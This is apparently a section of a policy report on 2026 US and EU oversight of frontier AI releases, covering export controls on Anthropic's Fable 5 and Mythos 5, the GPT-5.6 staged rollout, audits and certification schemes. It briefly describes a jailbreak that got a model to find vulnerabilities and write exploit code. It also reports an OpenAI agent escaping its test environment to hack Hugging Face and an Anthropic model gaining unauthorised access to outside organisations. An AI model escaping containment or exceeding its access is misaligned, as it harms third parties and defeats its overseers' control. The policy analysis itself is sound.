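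Frontier developers constantly argue about regulation, so this problem would come up often. An agency could protect itself by setting its criteria in advance and having assessors outside the negotiations record their findings before any dispute. The Pentagon did neither. Anthropic's track record, including the 18-month vetting, pointed towards trusting it, and Michael's memo identified no consistent standard that the company had since failed to meet.

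The rule in *Hesai* should also apply here, so a regulator that publicly labels a developer untrustworthy and makes it ineligible for a permission will generally need to show the developer the unclassified evidence and hear its reply first. Keeping the rating confidential, as bank supervisors do, might avoid the stigma, but there would still be a case for a hearing because a company can lose just as much from a secret downgrade.

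How much judges defer to a regulator will depend on the wording of its statute and on whether it can invoke national security. If Congress gave a licensing agency a definition as broad as the one in section 4713, the agency might restrict a developer without showing that the developer had been dishonest or broken a rule. The D.C. Circuit deferred in large part because of the military setting, and a civilian regulator of medical software would be unlikely to receive as much deference. But a regulator of frontier AI might invoke national security, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

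## United States control of individual frontier model releases in 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced two models off the market and then let them return, and OpenAI had held back a third model at the White House's request. The public record shows fairly well what officials did, but it is much less clear whether they were worried about the models, the safeguards or the companies.

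### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. Trump told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

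Coverage depends on what a model can do, so it should be the same for two developers with equally capable models. Trust matters more in choosing the partners, the organisations that may use a powerful model before everyone else. The order contains no criteria for that choice.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. A third clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on a model ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued over section 3(c) even if Commerce had breached it.

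### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy of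 the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government's reasons emerged gradually. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration then reluctantly used export control as a last resort. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

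Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

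Anthropic and the government agreed that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed broadly, hundreds of millions of users could have had that ability. The dispute was over whether the bypass gave users that ability or only help they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second answer. However, outsiders with access to the models and the Amazon report could check its claim but not the government's.

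Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later defended the decision at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed the risk assessment to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown, although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

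Kessler also said that Commerce does not need approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to send an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore withdraw an American model worldwide on its own. By contrast, a foreign factory can join the validated end-user programme only if all four departments on its committee agree.

Some evidence suggests that officials were reacting to the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the order as vindicating Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon. But Hegseth did not issue the letter. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix a serious fault, officials also had a respectable reason to treat it differently from a developer that would have fixed one, because the refusal was recent conduct that bore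 directly on the danger.

In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to pause or fix Fable 5, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. Anyone would need Commerce's answers to tell whether the controls reflected distrust of Anthropic or alarm about its model.

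### How the controls ended

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of named organisations without a licence. Releasing it first makes sense if the government trusted those organisations, since a careful user can make up for weak safeguards. Lutnick also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so the company's promises had some influence on the decision, but he did not explain how much.

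Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The cost was that Fable 5 now refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- Government evaluators would get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
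- Anthropic would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier, the commitments or simply two weeks of talks changed Lutnick's mind. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that settling the matter by private letter left no published standard for what had triggered the controls or what had satisfied the government. It warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness can lead to a recall. That seems a real danger, because the government depends on developers and their partners to report such problems.

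### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest comparison. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful.

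OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 with around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which companies took part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which may mean only that officials received their names. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from users and defenders.

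CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light, and the company released the model on 9 July. A White House official disputed that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But a week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

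The request to OpenAI is good evidence that the administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic. Still, Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, which kept Fable 5 from everyone for 18 days and Mythos 5 from its users for at least two weeks, while OpenAI received a request and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a limited preview. Timing explains much of this difference, since Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not. Prior cooperation explains less, because although OpenAI had shown the government its model in advance, Anthropic says the government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The remaining possible explanation is that Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix the fault, but public accounts conflict on whether it did.

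### The unpublished framework of August

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order had classified the capability test but not the framework. An official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

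Companies that attended a White House meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Forlini (2026) reported that only select companies would learn the details.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the capability threshold secret, because a developer that knew it could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what American testers look for. This doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because publishing how long a review takes, who decides and how a developer can object wouldn't reveal any test questions. As it is, a developer outside the meetings can't tell whether it is getting the same treatment as OpenAI.

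### Licensing without a statute

Dean Ball complained in June that the United States had acquired a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, develops the argument. It argues that by August the executive branch was deciding what standards powerful models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. It warns that an administration could secretly name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It also warns that an administration could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. The think tank concedes that another administration might have acted similarly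 against Mythos.

"Licensing" is a fair description of the system if refusing to volunteer can lead to a ban. The White House can reply that developers remain free to release models when they like, but Anthropic plainly was not between 12 and 30 June. OpenAI was legally free, but it was considering the government's request less than two weeks after Anthropic lost two products overnight. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route.

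It is also doubtful that export-control law gives Commerce this power. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from every country. A more basic problem is that the law restricts the "release" of technology, which traditionally means handing over something like source code. Fable 5's users get answers but never see the model's weights.

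Commerce might respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it millions of questions and training on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the regulations do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop them. The legal argument then depends on the same disputed fact as the policy argument. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, which may leave the question undecided.

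The strongest part of the government's national-security case is the need for speed. Someone could exploit a serious jailbreak within hours, whereas writing a regulation takes months and passing a statute takes longer. Officials may also have intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model that they can't share with its developer. These are good reasons to let the government suspend a model immediately, but weaker reasons to leave the developer without written evidence for the following two weeks. A statute could allow an emergency suspension that lapses after, say, ten days unless the agency gives the developer its unclassified reasons and a chance to answer them. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, so the main disagreement is about procedure.

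### The September accord

On 29 September six companies signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

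*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. A company that broke its commitments would mainly face embarrassment, although after June it might also worry about receiving an export-control letter.

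In December the White House set deadlines for the companies' promises. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor on time. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether the auditor is any good, especially since the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, as Boeing chose and paid the employees who certified its aircraft.

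All six signatories made the same promises, and none gets lighter oversight for keeping them, so the accord isn't trust-based regulation. It could still supply part of a track record for each company. If one has a working audit by spring and another has missed every deadline, a future regulator will have better evidence than their reputations.

### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three major proposals for frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

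The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as a bipartisan House bill, would have required audits, incident reports and risk-management plans in tiers based on a developer's size, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, the one in Transformer's comparison, sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that can block dangerous models without such standards would have to decide what "dangerous" means case by case. This is close to what officials did in June, except that the regulator would be acting under a statute.

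Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Deadlines matter most in this kind of scheme, because an agency could block a release by never answering. Automatic approval after a set period, which well-rated banks get for some applications, would be reckless for a model that might help people attack a power grid. A safer rule would require the agency to decide by a fixed date and let the developer go to court if it didn't.

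The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this industry. Resident evaluators would learn far more about a developer's habits than anyone could from its published reports. But they might become too comfortable, as the study of medical device inspectors suggests, so the agency would do well to rotate them.

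In all three proposals, the power to block a release depends on the model's danger, not the developer's trustworthiness. The developer's record could still matter, depending on how Congress words the test. If the regulator may consider only what a model can do, the record is irrelevant. If it may consider whether the safeguards are adequate, it will need to predict whether the developer will maintain them, monitor misuse and report failures. The regulator would reasonably be harder to convince if the developer had hidden its last jailbreak. Congress would do better to specify which past conduct counts, and for how long, than to let officials consider it without saying so.

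Placing the regulator in Commerce would not by itself give it the exemptions from the Administrative Procedure Act that cover the department's export controls. Unless Congress excluded the new powers from the Act, a developer could ask a court to review a final decision to block its model, and the agency would have to defend its reasoning. The Act also generally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it withdraws a licence, with exceptions for wilful violations and public safety. Anthropic had no such protection in June. Officials could still avoid these rules by using an export-control letter instead, so a new law would need to specify when they may use one.

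### An industry-run regulator

Another proposal is to let the industry run its own regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has to join. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal court.

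FINRA also has an unusually explicit rule for weighing its members' records. Under Rule 4111, it compares a firm's past misconduct, such as regulatory penalties and settled customer complaints, with that of firms of similar size. A firm far above the threshold may have to set aside money that it can't withdraw without permission. The firm can dispute the calculation, cut staff once to get below the threshold, or ask for a hearing. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would at least know what counted against it, whereas Anthropic did not know in June.

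An AI version of FINRA could pay salaries that the government can't match and update its tests faster than an agency could rewrite a regulation. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while only five to ten companies are at the AI frontier. That is too few for a meaningful comparison of records, and each member would help judge its direct rivals. The members might go easy on one another or act together against whichever was ahead. They would also need legal protection for setting common rules, since chatbot subscribers have already brought an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow development.

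The Constitution limits how much power an industry-run AI regulator could have. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation can't exercise that much government power without supervision. By the same reasoning, an industry-run AI regulator could run the tests and recommend a decision, but a government agency would need to be able to review any ban on a release before it took effect.

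## Better treatment for developers who sign a code or accept audits

In June 2026 Anthropic had no published way to regain the Commerce Department's confidence. In the European Union, an AI developer can get easier supervision by signing a code of practice that all its competitors can also sign. Some American proposals would go further and protect a developer from certain lawsuits if an approved private body had certified it.

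### What signing the EU code changes

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every company that provides a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties are broad, and it can be unclear, for example, how much cybersecurity is "adequate", so Article 56 provides for more detailed codes of practice. Independent experts wrote the current code, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a company use such a code to show that it complies with the Act.

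In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promises "increased trust" to companies that sign the code, because they are open about how they comply. Its AI Office, which supervises these companies, will focus on checking whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how it works.

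This is a sensible reason to ask more questions. But it depends on how much the regulator knows, and a signature is only a rough guide to that. A company that refuses to sign but explains itself fully should get fewer questions than a signatory that sends the AI Office vague documents.

Signing a code can also affect fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments the company made under a code. The guidelines describe this as a possible mitigating factor, but there is no fixed discount. A company that ignored its commitments would be unlikely to get a reduction.

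Signing the code doesn't prove that a company obeys the law, and even following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the copy of the code published by the Future of Life Institute. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it meets a harmonised European standard, and the code is a stopgap until such standards exist. The AI Office keeps all its powers over signatories, including the power to order a model off the market. The office can therefore largely recover from trusting the wrong signatory, provided it notices the mistake.

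### Who signed and who refused

An earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories. A later version lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight companies left the list, none of them a frontier developer, and one joined. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing.

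xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In 2025 it objected that the copyright provisions were an overreach and that other parts would harm innovation. A company that leaves out a chapter loses only the benefits of signing that chapter, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. If he is right about the scope, asking Meta to compare its measures with the code would push it towards doing more than the law requires. The Commission can answer that a gap between the two is not a violation, and that Meta may comply by any adequate means. But Meta would have to persuade the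 same officials who judged the code adequate that its own measures are adequate too.

Signing a code is weak evidence of a company's character. If nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments, signing places almost no burden on them, so a company that intends to cheat has every reason to sign. Signing becomes informative only if keeping the commitments is burdensome and the AI Office can catch companies that don't keep them.

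Signatories also get some influence over the rules through a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. In late 2025 the Commission was planning workshops on the technical signals that website owners can use to keep their material out of AI training. Signatories would be invited automatically and others would have to apply, although every provider would have to respect the resulting protocols, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. This preference for signatories is harder to justify than lighter supervision, because a company's technical advice is no less useful if it refuses to sign.

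### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. During that year it promised to assume good faith from signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. The Commission gave up little by promising this, since it couldn't have fined anyone during that time. The more useful benefit was close help from the AI Office in getting new models to market on time.

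The AI Office can now impose fines, but it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those aren't enough, as the European Commission explained before the Office could impose fines. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar approach, in which regulators try persuasion before penalties.

On 24 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some recipients must therefore have been companies that had not signed the code. The office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release.

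Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some providers received no safety questions because officials had already been in very close contact with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. On this account, officials chose companies by how they had behaved towards them, which is closer to using a track record than to rewarding companies for signing a code. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta got more questions than Google.

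OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code, and both have faced repeated questions. Last summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and then requested information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing.

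Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Signing evidently didn't protect either company from scrutiny once something had gone wrong. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. That seems right, because without such checks the AI Office would have to rely on signatories' own reports to decide whether to trust them.

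Companies that haven't signed the code may be losing some of their freedom to depart from it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, thinks the requests show that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the code is becoming a practical minimum for everyone, and signing mainly changes how a company proves its compliance.

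### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed a stronger reward than fewer questions. The government would license any number of private bodies to certify AI developers, and participation would be voluntary for developers. A certifier would check whether a developer met a "heightened standard of care". Ball doesn't fix that standard in advance, but his examples of useful precautions include resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illegal requests, and giving the government models to test before release.

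Certification would protect a developer from tort claims, meaning civil suits for harm, when a customer misused its model. The developer could still be sued under civil rights or consumer protection law. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, or if the certifier withdrew its certificate. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that overlooked violations.

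Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal, who probably has no money, but it generally couldn't sue the developer. An uncertified developer might have to defend its precautions in court. How much this protection is worth depends on how often courts would hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes, which is unsettled. Few developers will accept extra oversight to avoid lawsuits if courts would rarely hold them responsible. If courts would often do so, certification will be popular, but victims like the hospital will lose compensation they could otherwise have won from developers.

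Mistakes are also more harmful here than under the EU code. If the AI Office trusts the wrong signatory, it can change its mind and investigate. If a certifier approves a careless developer, the certificate may block the lawsuit that would have exposed the carelessness. By the reasoning in the first section, certification should require considerably more evidence than a signature provides.

California's SB 813, which was introduced and stalled in 2025, would have put a similar idea into law. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have appointed private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, after judging each one's plan for auditing AI and reducing its risks. Certifiers would have approved particular models and applications, and developers could have used the certificates as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, not only those over misuse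 by customers. The attorney general could have removed a certifier that ignored its own plan, lost its independence from the industry or let its methods become obsolete.

Illinois has since made third-party evaluation compulsory instead, through its frontier AI law, SB 315, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Because every large developer must have an audit, the state doesn't need to offer legal protection to attract volunteers.

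### Whether developers would choose lenient certifiers

The obvious objection to Ball's scheme is that developers would pick the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The danger would be greater with frontier AI because certifiers would have so few customers. A certifier with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left for a more lenient competitor.

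Ball anticipates a race to the bottom, and his proposal includes safeguards against it, chiefly government oversight of the certifiers. He also sees advantages in competition, because certifiers could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and a developer wouldn't be stuck with one slow agency. He thinks a central regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough to AI and would bring its own political problems.

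The threat to remove a certifier's licence is useful only if the government can recognise lenient work, which requires some of the expertise that private certifiers were supposed to supply. Officials wouldn't need all of that expertise, because they could repeat a random sample of a certifier's tests without being able to design the tests themselves.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that such checks help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which some factories had auditors assigned to them at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted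 less. Measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging whether an AI developer takes enough care, so the repeat checks might work less well for AI. But paying certifiers from a common fund and assigning them at random would be as feasible for AI as it was for factories.

Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Ball values, since a developer could no longer leave a slow or expensive certifier. That is probably worth accepting. Certifiers could still compete for licences by proposing better methods, and the government could let developers complain about delays without letting them choose who judges them. (The September White House accord has the weaker arrangement, in which each company hires its own auditor.)

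The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for related "regulatory markets", in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services. In an earlier version, written with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and the government would judge the regulators by their results. Developers could then no longer avoid oversight by choosing not to volunteer. But judging regulators by results works much better for common harms, such as fraud, than for rare catastrophes.

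### State laws that sort developers by size

California, New York and Illinois don't lighten developers' duties in return for voluntary steps such as signing a code or accepting audits. Their frontier AI laws cover companies based mainly on computing power and size. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its heavier duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law are broadly similar but differ in some details, such as New York's requirement that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours.

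New York's original bill required outside audits, but the final law does not. California added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. Developers must instead disclose whether they used outside evaluators. According to CSIS, the most demanding American proposals have failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice have become law.

Revenue is much easier to measure than trustworthiness, and a company can't lower it by impressing inspectors. A size threshold also spares small companies the cost of compliance. But it ignores how a company behaves, so a dishonest developer with $400 million in revenue escapes many duties that an honest one with $600 million has to meet.

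### The records that SB 53 could supply

SB 53 could give a later regulator much of the evidence needed to reward a good record, though the law itself doesn't reward one. The table lists the main sources of that evidence.

| Record | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework, with reasons for any important change | Whether the developer keeps its commitments | The developer writes the commitments |
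| Report published with each new frontier model | What risks it assessed and whether outsiders helped | Companies may black out sensitive parts |
| Incident reports to the state's emergency office, due in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | How promptly it admits problems | Companies that look harder find more |
| Regular summaries to the same office of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models | Hazards that customers never see | Officials may be unable to check them |
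| Employees' warnings, which the law protects from retaliation | Deliberate concealment | A warning may be mistaken |
| Penalties won by the attorney general | Proven violations | There may be very few |

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models. A proven lie would be especially useful evidence because it would cast doubt on everything else the company had reported. But the penalties are small, at up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a company with just over $500 million, while the EU Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. A regulator that could also put a developer in a stricter tier would have a much stronger deterrent.

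If a regulator used these records for ratings and simply counted broken promises, companies would have a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every new model for three weeks, and another promises to use outsiders "where appropriate". The first breaks its promise if it allows only two weeks even once, while the second could skip outside testing for years without clearly breaking its promise. A regulator would do better to set a common minimum, measure every company against it, and give credit for going further.

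Incident counts have a similar problem, because a developer with excellent monitoring may report ten incidents while a careless one notices only two. Regulators can judge developers more fairly by how promptly and honestly they report than by the total, especially when an outsider discovers an incident first and the regulator can check when the company knew. Anyone who works with AI providers can now report violations confidentially through the EU's whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These reports may help regulators find incidents that companies leave out, much as Dinesh Thakur helped the FDA with Ranbaxy.

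Access is another obstacle. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, and the state will anonymise its annual summaries of them. This probably encourages companies to be frank. But a federal agency or another state couldn't build a company's track record from anonymous summaries, so a trust-based scheme would need a law that let officials share the original reports. Those reports would also need to be comparable, and California still has to settle how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. *Trust but Verify* identifies both among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

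A national registry could fill some of the gaps. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested their most advanced models and what they knew about the risks. They would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Registered developers wouldn't need to meet any safety standard. But because they would all answer the same questions, officials could compare them more fairly than they can using frameworks that each company designs for itself.

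## Legal limits on treating companies differently

Suppose Congress creates a three-tier licence for frontier AI. Developers in the bottom tier must wait for a government test before each release. Those in the middle tier must notify the regulator and can release after 30 days unless it objects. Those in the top tier can release at once and submit their test results afterwards. A developer reaches the top tier by passing an audit and going five years without a serious violation, as defined in the statute. Any developer can apply. If the regulator refuses, it must give written reasons, which the developer can challenge in court.

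Other licensing proposals would license activities. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests that a cloud company might need a licence to host the training of a frontier model, while the developer might need one to train it and another to release it. Two developers doing the same thing would need the same licence. Under the three-tier statute, one might wait months longer than the other, which would give it a reason to sue.

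A legal challenge to the statute would probably fail in American, EU and British courts. The outcome under trade law is less certain, because foreign companies may find the five-year rule harder to meet. But small changes to the statute could make it unlawful.

### Authority from Congress

An American agency can treat companies differently only if Congress has given it that power, as the FDA found when it wanted to waive review for precertified software makers. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), on tariffs President Trump imposed under a 1977 emergency-powers law. The law let him "regulate" or "prohibit" imports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the government argued that a tariff is milder than a ban, so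 a power to ban should include it. Six justices disagreed, reasoning that tariffs differ in kind from the law's other powers, none of which raises revenue.

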